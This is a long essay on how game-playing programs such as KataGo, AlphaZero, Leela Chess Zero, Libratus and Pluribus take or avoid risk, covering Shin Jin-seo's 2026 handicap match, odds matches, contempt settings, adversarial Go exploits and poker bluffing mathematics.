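Whether KataGo should take a risk when it is losing can depend on which opponent it assumes. Suppose solid play gives it a 5% chance of winning against an equal copy of itself. It could instead set a trap that wins outright if the opponent misses the right reply but leaves only a 2% chance if the opponent finds it. If the copy misses the reply 1% of the time, the trap wins about 3% of the time, so KataGo should play solidly. Against a weaker opponent who misses it 20% of the time, the trap wins about 22% of the time. Solid play would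 also do better against this opponent, but even if it won 15% of the time, the trap would be the better choice whenever the opponent missed the reply more than about 13% of the time.

Handicap mode exploits an opponent's weaknesses only to a limited extent, because it models the opponent as KataGo with less search, and humans make different mistakes. They forget things and get nervous, but they also memorise long sequences that no small search would find.

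### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, taking a two-stone handicap. With White receiving half a point of komi, Shin started about 18 points ahead. He told Kim Eun-young (2026) of the *Busan Ilbo* that he chose the handicap himself and still considers even games out of reach.

The time limits favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), a Chinese newspaper. Morse says that FineArt, a Chinese program, wins roughly 90% of its games against other professionals at the same two-stone handicap on a public server, but those games are casual and allow only a minute per move.

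Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, as Lee Bok-jin (2026) of the *Segye Ilbo* reported. With its second stone, on move 3, KataGo approached a corner loosely from an unusual distance. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of choosing the best moves. He first played too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre, which he lost.

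In the second game Shin played the "flying knife", one of the longest of the standard corner sequences that Go players call joseki. Players consider its result even, and it fills much of a corner, which leaves less of the board on which to lose the 18 points. Morse thinks KataGo followed the sequence because it evaluated it as a difficult fight, although Shin had memorized the replies. KataGo attacked strongly in the middle of the game and Shin thought for a while that he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after 290 moves, according to Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026), also in the *Segye Ilbo*.

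Shin won the third game more easily, by 11.5 points in 221 moves, Kang Seong-jeon (2026) reported in *ETNews*. He told Kim that he was confident before move 100 because he expected the outlines of the territories to change little after that. Shin lost about seven points over the game, and Morse thinks he gave up some of them deliberately to simplify the position. If so, he was trading points for certainty while far ahead, as AlphaGo had done against Ke Jie. Shin said afterwards that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, and that he would like to try again on harder terms, according to *Edaily* (2026).

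The blog post *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* (Live in the Future, 2026) subtracts Shin's winning margins from the value of the handicap. It concludes that KataGo outplayed him by at least 18 points in the first game, 13.5 in the second and 7 in the third, and that humans close the gap when they stop fighting. The post warns that three games are too few to show this. The method also makes the opponent look stronger than it was when a player gives up points on purpose. And Shin did fight late in the second game, and still won.

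### Was handicap mode on?

KataGo probably played at least the second and third games without the setting that makes it more aggressive in handicap games. Morse says the setting was off and that KataGo was therefore "not as aggressive as it's supposed to be for a handicap game". He also reports that the sponsors may turn it on next year, along with thinking during the opponent's turn, which suggests that it wasn't already on.

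The odd third move of the first game is evidence on the other side. Morse at first took it as a sign of handicap mode, since a stronger player often begins a handicap game with an unfamiliar move. KataGo's search has a small random element, so the move could have occurred in normal mode, but he considers this extremely unlikely and has no other explanation. Morse was a commentator on the match, not an organiser, so his account is less authoritative than the program's configuration file.

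Shin therefore very likely played against KataGo with its most aggressive setting turned off, which limits what the match can show about how superhuman programs play when they are behind.

### Why KataGo did not gamble

After the match, Shin described KataGo's weakness as being "too perfect". "Even when it falls behind, it refuses to take low-probability gambits," he told *The Korea Economic Daily*, in the English version that Live in the Future quotes.

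This seems to contradict the rule that a player who wants to win should take more risks when behind. A common and partly correct explanation is that the program chooses moves as if every reply will be perfect, so a bluff has no value to it. But this doesn't explain why it would prefer solid moves. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so if both sides played perfectly from a lost position, every move would lose. A program that chose moves only by whether they win would then have no reason to prefer a solid move to a wild one, and its moves might look as erratic as AlphaGo's did at the end of the fourth game against Lee.

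KataGo, however, expects its opponent to play about as well as it does, not perfectly, because its value estimates come from games against itself, in which both sides make mistakes. The rule about gambling still holds, but the spread of results it relies on has to come from the players' mistakes. A trap that would fool Shin one time in five may fool a copy of KataGo only one time in a hundred, in which case KataGo would evaluate it as a bad bet. This explains the missing gambits without assuming that KataGo dislikes risk.

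The score term also discourages gambits. With c at 0.5, a gambit that loses five points on average has to raise the probability of winning by about 4 percentage points to break even. When KataGo starts 18 points behind a strong opponent, few moves raise it that much. The score term would then favor sound play that gains a fraction of a point at a time, which is also how programs usually beat professionals in even games. Morse says the human typically makes a series of errors worth about a fifth of a point each, too small to count as mistakes.

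Both reasons follow from how KataGo works, but measuring how much each contributed would take an experiment. KataGo is open source, so anyone could replay the positions in which Shin led and compare its moves with handicap mode on and off, and with different weights on the score. If KataGo's assumption about its opponent matters most, turning on handicap mode should be enough to make it play the gambits.

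Shin's remark also overgeneralizes about the games. KataGo attacked hard in the second game, and it entered the flying knife, which its evaluation rated as complicated. Morse has also studied a game between two copies of KataGo in which the losing side chose the most complicated way available to avoid a one-point loss. So KataGo does complicate the game when it is behind, if the complications would trouble an opponent of its own strength.

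### Who avoids the fight

According to the *Yangcheng Evening News*, when an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human professionals are almost certain that it has already worked out the answer. They therefore avoid fights and try to keep whatever lead the handicap gives them. The live auction described earlier had a similar result. These games, like Kasparov's cautious match against Deep Blue, are therefore a poor baseline for how aggressively humans play.

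Most people assume that programs win fights by calculating further, but Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several positions was better once the calculation ended. This is one commentator's opinion, based on games in which KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. If he is right, some of the apparent risk in KataGo's moves comes from judgments about whole-board positions that a human could not verify by reading further ahead.

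### How human play changed

Professionals' moves improved after strong Go programs became publicly available, which suggests that AlphaGo's unusual moves were not gambles that happened to work, since professionals who copied such gambles should have done worse. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared 750,990 moves by professionals, from before and after the programs became available, with a Go program's preferred moves. The professionals improved mainly by making fewer errors and by making their worst error in each game smaller. The improvement was largest early in the game, where players can most easily apply what they have studied at home.

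Minkyu Shin and co-authors (2023) studied novelty in 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the chance of winning, and they counted a decision as novel if it did not appear in the earlier games. After AlphaGo, novel decisions became more common and more closely associated with good play. In *Unleashing human potential*, Shin concludes that AI can prompt people to break away from traditional strategies.

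One example is the early invasion of a corner at the 3-3 point, the intersection three lines in from both edges. Teachers used to discourage it because it takes a small, safe territory but leaves the opponent strong on the outside. Programs often played it early in the game, and professionals began to do the same. Although the move had looked wrong, it was cautious because it secures territory at once.

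Both studies measure quality with a Go program, so a player who merely copies the program's openings will score well. A higher score also does not show that a move suits the person playing it. David Silver recounts in Dharna and colleagues that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games, rediscovered the traditional joseki in training and then dropped some in favour of its own. Professionals studied these novel replacements until they became standard. Live in the Future cites research by the Korean Baduk League, Korea's professional Go league, in which professionals chose KataGo's preferred move 28.5% of the time on average and Shin Jin-seo chose it 37.5% of the time.

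Morse thinks the lasting change is greater flexibility. Programs showed that a player can leave almost any standard sequence unfinished and play elsewhere on the board. He says top professionals now generally rely on their own judgment against each other and no longer apply most of what they learn from playing AI. The professionals who changed their openings were not simply playing more boldly.

### How amateurs beat KataGo

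In 2022 researchers trained an "adversary", a program whose only task was to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) reports that it won more than 99% of its games when KataGo played without search and more than 97% when KataGo used some search. The adversary was otherwise so weak that human amateurs could beat it, but humans could learn its method and use it themselves, according to *Scientific American*.

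In the best-known method, the attacker first makes a small group that can survive on its own and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from the outside, often while playing elsewhere as a distraction. A competent amateur would see the danger and rescue the ring, but KataGo does not defend it until too late, and the attacker captures it and wins the game.

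Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. A likely cause is that copies of KataGo seldom made and attacked such rings of stones in training, so the network never had to learn to judge them correctly. A column in The Asia Business Daily (2023) instead suggests that such play works because AI learns from professional games and has no answer to moves that no professional would make. That cannot be the main reason, because KataGo learned through self-play and easily beats ordinary weak players.

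KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win until shortly before it lost the ring. By its own evaluation, its moves had almost no outcome variance, but neither its high estimate nor its calm play showed that this evaluation could be wrong. Lee had exploited a smaller gap of the same kind with move 78 in 2016. In both cases, the program gave itself a high chance of winning in a position that its training and search had covered badly.

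KataGo's developers later trained it on these positions, and Morse says the obvious versions of the attack no longer work. He also expects many other weaknesses to remain, most of them harder for humans to understand. Tests in 2024 support this. The researchers tried three defences, including further training against attackers and a different network design, and newly trained adversaries beat all three.

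Shin Jin-seo used none of these adversarial methods in his July 2026 match. Morse, who estimates that KataGo is within about 14 points of perfect play, thinks Shin could have tried them but that doing so would have spoiled the match. That estimate applies to positions that arise when strong players meet, and an adversary deliberately steers the game away from them.

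## Chess engines from AlphaZero onward, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 DeepMind applied the approach behind its Go programs to chess, producing AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with only the rules, trained by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, the leading traditional engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Unlike Deep Blue, it had no opening book and no piece values set by hand, so its sacrifices came from what it learned in self-play.

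### Why AlphaZero looked risky

Kasparov (2018), in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, an editorial in *Science*, wrote that AlphaZero seemed to him to value active pieces over material and chose positions that "looked risky and aggressive". He contrasted this with the usual expectation that machines would approach perfection through "endless dry maneuvering" and many draws. An active piece is one that can reach many useful squares. Material is the total value of a player's pieces, with a knight or bishop traditionally counted as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. A sacrifice gives up material for other advantages, such as open lines towards the enemy king.

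Google DeepMind (2018) summarised similar reactions from other players as praise for a "highly dynamic" style unlike that of any earlier engine. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a women's international master, reviewed nearly 1,000 of AlphaZero's games for their book *Game Changer* (2019). Sadler told VentureBeat that traditional engines "can drift when faced with positions with no concrete and calculable solution", while AlphaZero imposed its style on a very wide range of positions. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, made a similar impression. The grandmaster Andrew Tang scored 4 points out of 44 against an early version and afterwards singled out its knight sacrifice on f2, a square next to the castled white king, according to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*.

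These are expert impressions, mostly of how AlphaZero and Leela differed from older engines. They don't establish that either program sacrificed more often than a human attacker such as Kasparov.

AlphaZero gave less weight to material because it learned to predict the result of the game, so a pawn was worth only what it added to the expected result. That objective also gave it no reason to seek or avoid variance. A win counted as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so a certain draw was worth the same as an even chance of winning or losing.

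Kasparov thought that AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth" about chess because no programmer's prejudices had shaped it. Later results make this doubtful and indicate that the strongest chess need not look like AlphaZero's. Stockfish, which has since added a neural network of its own, beat Leela 59–41 in the April 2026 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), according to the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). Leela had also lost the previous six finals, scoring between 41.5 and 48.

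### A queen sacrifice that depends on one pawn

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a queen sacrifice that AlphaZero found while analysing a position early in a game. White wants to develop a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it further, to g5, which invites Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The position is the same as if the bishop had gone there directly, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

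In the critical line, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the middle of the board. Black then moves a knight so that the bishop behind it attacks the queen. Most players would try to save the queen, but White captures the knight with a pawn, lets the bishop take the queen, and then captures the bishop. White has given up nine points of material for seven.

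But Black's king has lost the bishop that protected it, and White's bishop now points at the squares beside the king. White's pawn capture has also opened a line down the edge of the board for a rook to attack the pawn on h6. If the rook takes that pawn, it threatens checkmate on the next move. White can also advance another pawn to attack h6 and open the line further. Schut and colleagues report that White is better here but would be losing if Black's pawn were still on h7.

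AlphaZero prepared the queen sacrifice with a quiet bishop move several turns earlier, though a spectator who sees only the sacrifice might call it a wild gamble. A grandmaster who took part in the study chose the direct bishop move and later called AlphaZero's detour "clever". AlphaZero did not expect to give up its queen, because in its main line Black avoids the sacrifice by exchanging knights at once. For the bishop move to work, White only needs to do well if Black allows the sacrifice.

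### Why humans avoid such positions

The queen sacrifice is an example of one of the "concepts" Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines its search had rejected, and looked for a pattern in the neural network's internal activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line. They kept the patterns that helped a weaker version of AlphaZero choose better moves and that were better represented by AlphaZero's games than by human games.

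Four leading grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations, and then solved new puzzles. The share of AlphaZero's moves they found rose for all four, from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. The results suggest that top players can learn some of these concepts, but each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles, and the study had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's answers.

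One concept that a grandmaster failed to learn involved neglecting king safety. In one puzzle for this concept, White is a pawn down and advances the pawns in front of its king, which breaks two basic rules of chess. But the grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's plan noted that White had "zero counterplay" to fear and was in no hurry. Black's pieces were too passive to reach the exposed king.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero can accept complicated positions like these because it has more computing power. They explain that humans sometimes choose a slightly worse move because it is "safer", meaning they are less at risk of making a mistake later.

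For example, suppose a sacrifice wins if the player finds ten exact moves and loses otherwise. A human who finds each move 95% of the time would win about 60% of the games, with a variance of 0.24, close to the maximum. A program that finds each move 99.9% of the time would win 99%, with a variance of 0.01, so the same sacrifice is much riskier for the human. Schut and colleagues did not measure variance this way, and they offer their explanation as a conjecture. It is consistent with AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games, since a program that relied on real gambles should have lost some.

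AlphaZero was also less adventurous than humans in some situations. According to Schut and colleagues, humans in drawn positions often complicate the game in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake, while AlphaZero looks for the best plan, complicated or not. They say that it assumes optimal play, though more exactly it learned, like KataGo, from games against an opponent of its own strength. When ahead, humans tend to simplify and finish quickly, but AlphaZero sometimes preferred a slow win because its training did not penalise long games.

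### Strategic tension

Using an index of strategic tension, Cerioli and colleagues found that tension peaked higher in grandmaster games but lasted longer in TCEC games between engines. The index is based on a network that links two pieces if one attacks or defends the other. It also links a piece to an empty square if the piece could capture an enemy that moved there. The index is the network's largest eigenvalue, which lies between the average and the maximum number of links per piece or square.

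In both groups, tension rose for about 15 moves, stayed high until about move 30, and then fell as pieces left the board. The human games had a larger surplus of attacks over defences, so the grandmasters were more aggressive by that measure. However, an attacking link means only that a capture is possible, not that a player chose to be aggressive.

Tension counts possible captures without considering what would follow from them, so it does not measure risk. A position can be tense even if every line from it leads to a draw, and a single move can decide a quiet endgame. Cerioli and colleagues also generated a game in which both sides always chose a move that maximised tension. The tension score rose to about 10.4 and stayed near that level, but neither side made progress.

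Longer tension also did not make it easier to turn an advantage into a win. Players who were at least a pawn ahead at move 20 won about 71% of the time in the human games and 59% in the engine games. In both groups, Stockfish's evaluations of decisive and drawn games began to diverge before tension peaked. Cerioli and colleagues therefore attribute the later fall in tension to the result being largely settled.

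The comparison is harder to interpret because organisers of engine tournaments usually set the first moves, and they often choose unbalanced positions because top engines otherwise draw most of their games. According to Cerioli and colleagues, official rules did not let Leela select openings from a database until 2023. In their evaluations, one side had an advantage within the first few moves of the engine games, while human games stayed close to even throughout the opening. Early tension in the engine games may therefore reflect the organisers' choices more than the engines' own.

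Humans do not invent most of their openings either, and often follow memorised theory until about move 20. Cerioli and colleagues attribute the higher peaks of tension in human games to the positions that theory produces, so the difference in peaks may be due more to the openings than to the players. The slower decline in tension in engine games is better evidence about the players, though an unusual opening can affect play long after the set moves end. Cerioli and colleagues say tension fell more slowly in drawn engine games mainly because engine games last longer.

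One of their experiments partly avoids the problem, because its games all began with six moves by each side from grandmaster games. Tension in these games rose as Stockfish searched deeper, so deeper calculation seems to sustain tension even from human openings. But the experiment compares Stockfish with weaker versions of itself. A better test would give engines the positions that grandmasters had reached at move 20 and compare how the engines and the grandmasters continued.

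### Bold moves that were mistakes

AlphaZero's sacrifices usually held up under deep calculation. Human masters also called the chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* aggressive, but it does not calculate ahead. Researchers at Google DeepMind used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million online games. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict those estimates. During a game, the network plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

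In one game against a human, the network gave up a knight for a pawn on move 11 to draw the enemy king into the open. Stockfish evaluated the sacrifice as unsound, but the opponent could gain an advantage only by playing precisely. He or she made a serious mistake six moves later and soon lost. In another game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and evaluated its position as better, then changed its evaluation on the next move. The masters who analysed the game agreed with Stockfish that the first evaluation was wrong.

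The network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, yet the masters found its style quite different from Stockfish's. This may be partly because it plays the move with the highest estimated value, which favours moves it has overrated. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, and each estimate contains some error. If all 30 moves were equally good and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the chosen move would on average be overrated by about two standard deviations. Searching through the opponent's replies would expose many of these errors, but the network does no search, so it can rate an unsound sacrifice as the best move.

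The network's online rating against other programs was only 2299, almost 600 points lower than against humans. In most of its losses to programs, it made a single tactical mistake that the opponent punished. But the gap does not measure how much its style benefited from human weakness, because few humans on the site play against programs, so ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. Humans also resign lost games, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing won games. Since it rated every forced win as 100%, it could switch between winning plans until it made a mistake. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions.

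### Contempt settings

The search-free network benefited from human mistakes without any setting designed for that purpose. Programmers can also add such a setting, called "contempt", which makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. The simplest version lowers the value of a draw, so the engine avoids safe moves that a stronger player shouldn't need.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw counts 0.5 | Value if a draw counts 0.4 |
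|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 20% | 75% | 5% | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Sharp | 35% | 40% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.51 |

In this invented example, the engine normally chooses the solid move, but with contempt it switches to the sharp one once the value of a draw falls below about 0.43. Under the usual scoring, the sharp move's result has about 2.6 times the variance of the solid move's, so contempt can increase risk in the strict sense.

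Leela's version is closer to KataGo's handicap mode. It adjusts the network's estimated chances of a win, draw and loss for an assumed difference in strength. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, credits this feature for a March 2024 match in which Leela played grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights. A later method, search contempt, changes how Leela's search models its opponent's replies.

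### Odds matches against grandmasters

In a game at "odds", the stronger player starts without a piece. An ordinary engine, like an ordinary Go program in a handicap game, underestimates how often its opponent will make mistakes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the Leela odds programs and tunes their settings, wrote in the forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) that these programs instead maximise the chance of a win or draw against a human "of around the level implied by the handicap". He thinks a move with a 1% chance of saving the game is better than one with a 0.001% chance, even if both lose against perfect play.

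Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) introduced a network trained specially for odds games and reported its match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, who had worked on Deep Blue, narrowly won a match with much longer thinking times, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reported the results of three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. The remaining results here come from two later posts by Kaufman on the project's site, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

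| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Human's thinking time | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Classical | Lost narrowly |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Queen | Bullet (about a minute) | Drawn match |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Knight | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
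| Grandmasters in the world top 50, February to December 2025 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Club players to international masters, November 2025 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

The November 2025 event in Jerusalem is the best evidence that the programs don't win only because humans rush. The players had prize money at stake and far more time than Leela, which moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won through complicated tactics and lost when its opponents simplified into winning endgames. Everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, and some players who scored 90–92% lost despite starting a rook ahead.

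The time limit still mattered a great deal. Kaufman estimated that Leela's level at rook odds was about 600 rating points lower in the Jerusalem games than in blitz, compared with a usual gap of about 500 between the two speeds. This comparison is rough because the blitz opponents were much stronger than those in Jerusalem. In classical games, he estimated that Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, when giving knight odds, and with one rated about 2400 when giving rook odds.

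Leela can also lose points because of how it models its opponent. It assumes the human is strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws while stronger ones play on, which helps explain why Leela's rating in Jerusalem was 2417 against titled players but 2321 overall. The programs exploit the mistakes expected from humans at an assumed level, and don't adapt to a particular person's habits.

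This kind of exploitation does not always look aggressive. In the 2026 challenge, Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight. Leela often aimed for closed positions in which the human could not make progress without giving back material. Kasparov had sought similar positions against Deep Blue. Defeating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Among the international masters and grandmasters who tried at the slower speed, only Xiong finished with a winning score.

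For the next challenge, Leela kept its queen and started without both knights instead. Kaufman considered this a slightly larger handicap but expected more exciting games, because Leela is "more likely to take risks trying to win when it has a queen".

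## Poker, Stratego and mahjong programs, 2017 to 2026

Poker, Stratego and mahjong players hide information from each other, unlike chess and Go players, who can see the whole board. If a poker player bets heavily only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to recognise those hands, so even an equilibrium strategy has to include bluffs. Libratus, a poker program that beat four professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times what its opponents thought sensible. Ataraxos, which beat the most successful Stratego player in history, made bluffs that human players considered too risky. By contrast, the mahjong program Suphx stood out for its defence.

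### How often to bluff

Suppose two poker players reach the last round of betting with P dollars in the pot, and one of them bets B. The bettor holds either a hand that is certain to win or a worthless hand that wins only if the opponent folds. An opponent who calls, or matches the bet, gains P + B if it was a bluff and loses B if it was not. If a share x of the bets are bluffs, calling gains on average

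x(P + B) − (1 − x)B

Folding gains nothing, so the opponent is indifferent between calling and folding when

x = B / (P + 2B)

If the bettor bluffs more often than this, the opponent profits by always calling. If the bettor bluffs less often, the opponent can fold every time, so the bettor earns less from strong hands.

The same reasoning gives the opponent's calling rate. A bluff wins the pot, P, when the opponent folds and loses the bet, B, when the opponent calls, so it breaks even if the opponent calls with probability P/(P + B).

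| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the opponent calls | Average gain with the winning hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 67% | 1.33 pots |
| The pot | 33% | 50% | 1.50 pots |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 33% | 1.67 pots |
| Twenty times the pot | 49% | 5% | 1.95 pots |

In this simplified game the bettor does best with the largest possible bet, even though almost half of those bets are bluffs. Good players still had reason to distrust such bets, because the calculation assumes that the opponent can never beat the bettor's strong hands. In a real game the opponent may beat them and win the whole bet. A huge bet is therefore sound only when the bettor's strong hands beat nearly everything the opponent could hold.

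### What variance costs a professional

A bluff breaks even on average at every size in the table, but its variance is the pot times the bet (P × B). With $100 in the pot, the standard deviation of the result is $100 for a pot-sized bluff and about $450 for a bluff of twenty times the pot. Both bluffs have the same value to a program that counts only expected chips.

A professional has to make a bankroll last. A player who wants that bankroll to grow as fast as possible over the long run would maximise the average logarithm of its size. With $20,000, this player would consider the $2,000 bluff as bad as a certain loss of about $5, and the $100 bluff as bad as a certain loss of 25 cents. With only $4,000, the $2,000 bluff would be as bad as losing about $38.

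The larger bet also earns an extra $45 on average when the bettor has the winning hand. Across both kinds of hand, the player with $20,000 should still prefer the larger bet, but the player with $4,000 does better by betting the pot. Variance can justify smaller bets for a professional who is short of money, but it does not explain why well-funded professionals avoided large ones.

### How Libratus and Pluribus learned

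Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built Libratus and Pluribus at Carnegie Mellon University to play no-limit Texas hold'em. Libratus played against one opponent at a time, and Pluribus played at a table of six. In hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Two players start each hand with forced bets called blinds, and any player may go "all-in" by betting all their chips.

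Both programs used versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play that *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes for Pluribus. The program begins with random play. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much more or less each alternative would have won. It adds these differences to a running total for each action, called that action's regret, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If raising has a regret of 30, calling 10, and folding a negative number, the program will next raise 75% of the time and call 25%.

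The regrets are measured in chips, with no penalty for variance. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies approaches an equilibrium. This is not guaranteed with six players, and a player who follows one equilibrium can still lose if the others follow different ones. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans in practice, without requiring an equilibrium.

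Pluribus calculated a rough strategy for the whole game before playing, which took eight days on one server and cost about $144 in rented computing time. During play, it refined this strategy by searching ahead. Before acting, it calculated what it would do with every possible hand, so that its bets would not reveal which one it held.

The design of Pluribus's search also affected how boldly it played. When the search reached its limit, each player could continue with the original strategy or with one of three versions biased towards folding, calling or raising. In an earlier two-player method, only the opponent had this choice. Brown and Sandholm report that this gave opponents too much power and made the searching program relatively conservative, so they gave Pluribus the same choice.

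### Libratus and the overbet

Libratus played 120,000 hands against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou in January 2017 and won by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind, the larger forced bet, is the usual unit for win rates. Two years earlier, a program called Claudico had lost to professionals by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands, although this result was on the edge of statistical significance even after 80,000 hands, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021).

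Libratus differed most visibly from its opponents in the size of its bets. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown says humans would bet between $25 and $100 into a pot of $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes went all-in for thousands of dollars when the pot held only one or two hundred. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) reports that some of Libratus's overbets (bets larger than the pot) were twenty times the pot. Libratus also made unusually small bets. McAulay said that it split its bets among three, four or five sizes and that no human could do this.

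Strong players had ignored huge overbets for years because they associated them with bad players who went all-in for no reason. Brown recalls professionals with the second-best possible hand thinking for five minutes about whether to call, which he took as a sign that Libratus was playing well. A balanced bet makes calling and folding about equally good for many hands, so it should lead to hard decisions, but unfamiliar bets would also make a human hesitate.

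Libratus made overbets that humans found hard to answer, but it would have made the same bets against a copy of itself. Brown and Sandholm say that it approximated an equilibrium and did not try to detect weaknesses in its opponents. Its overbets can therefore be explained without Dharna and colleagues' conclusion that a strong enough AI will exploit patterns in human expectations.

The professionals had a good chance to find weaknesses in Libratus. Every evening they received a log of all the cards it had held that day, whereas Brown estimates that a player normally sees an opponent's cards in about a third of hands. Scharre reports that they found situations Libratus had not worked out well, and that its developers ran further calculations on them overnight. Its strategy changed during the match only to fix these weaknesses.

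### Pluribus against the professionals

In Pluribus's main test, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days with five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. In a second test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies. The copies could not collude, because each had no information identifying its opponents.

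| Test | Hands | Pluribus's win rate, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies, Elias or Ferguson | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |
| Elias alone | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Ferguson alone | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |

Facebook AI, which worked on Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, calculated that the first result would be worth about $5 a hand at a dollar a chip. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning, and the result was significant (p = 0.028). A two-sided test, which also allows for Pluribus losing, would put the result just outside the usual 5% limit.

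Ferguson's result alone was not statistically significant. Brown and Sandholm suggest that he may have lost less than Elias because of luck, skill or a conservative style, as he tended to fold in difficult situations that he did not recognise. If his style was responsible, caution helped a human limit his losses against a stronger program.

These win rates are corrected for luck. Without the correction, Pluribus lost chips overall in the main test, as *Playing the Player* (2025) points out. The correction uses estimates of what each situation is worth to remove the effects of the cards and of Pluribus's own random choices. According to Brown and Sandholm, it is unbiased, so the average stays right even when those estimates are wrong. It does not remove the effects of human decisions, so a professional who was good at calling bluffs would still have gained from calling them. This conflicts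 with the view in *Playing the Player* that the correction measures how closely Pluribus followed its own ideal strategy, which would make the victory partly circular.

The correction cut the variance by a factor of about nine, which implies a standard error of around 75 for the uncorrected result. With that error, a program with a true win rate of 48 would lose chips over 10,000 hands about a quarter of the time. Results in this form of poker vary widely even between players of similar strength, so the raw loss is weak evidence against Pluribus.

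### Where Pluribus departed from human habit

"Limping" means entering a hand by calling the big blind instead of raising. Professionals have long considered it a mistake for everyone except the player in the small blind, who has already put in half of the big blind. In line with this view, Pluribus limped early in its training but gradually stopped.

Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus made "donk bets" "far more often than professional humans do", though they give no figures. A player who has only called in one round normally waits in the next for the previous aggressor to bet again, and a donk bet is a bet made without waiting. Most humans avoid it because they see it as a weak move, according to Carnegie Mellon University. By betting this way more often, Pluribus played more aggressively than the professionals in this respect.

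Pluribus also chose unusual bet sizes, but from a limited set. Its designers let it consider between one and 14 sizes in its advance calculations, based on the sizes that earlier versions had used most. In the last two rounds, the first player to bet could choose only half the pot, the whole pot or all-in. Some of its aggression in those rounds may reflect this limit, because any first bet larger than the pot had to be all-in.

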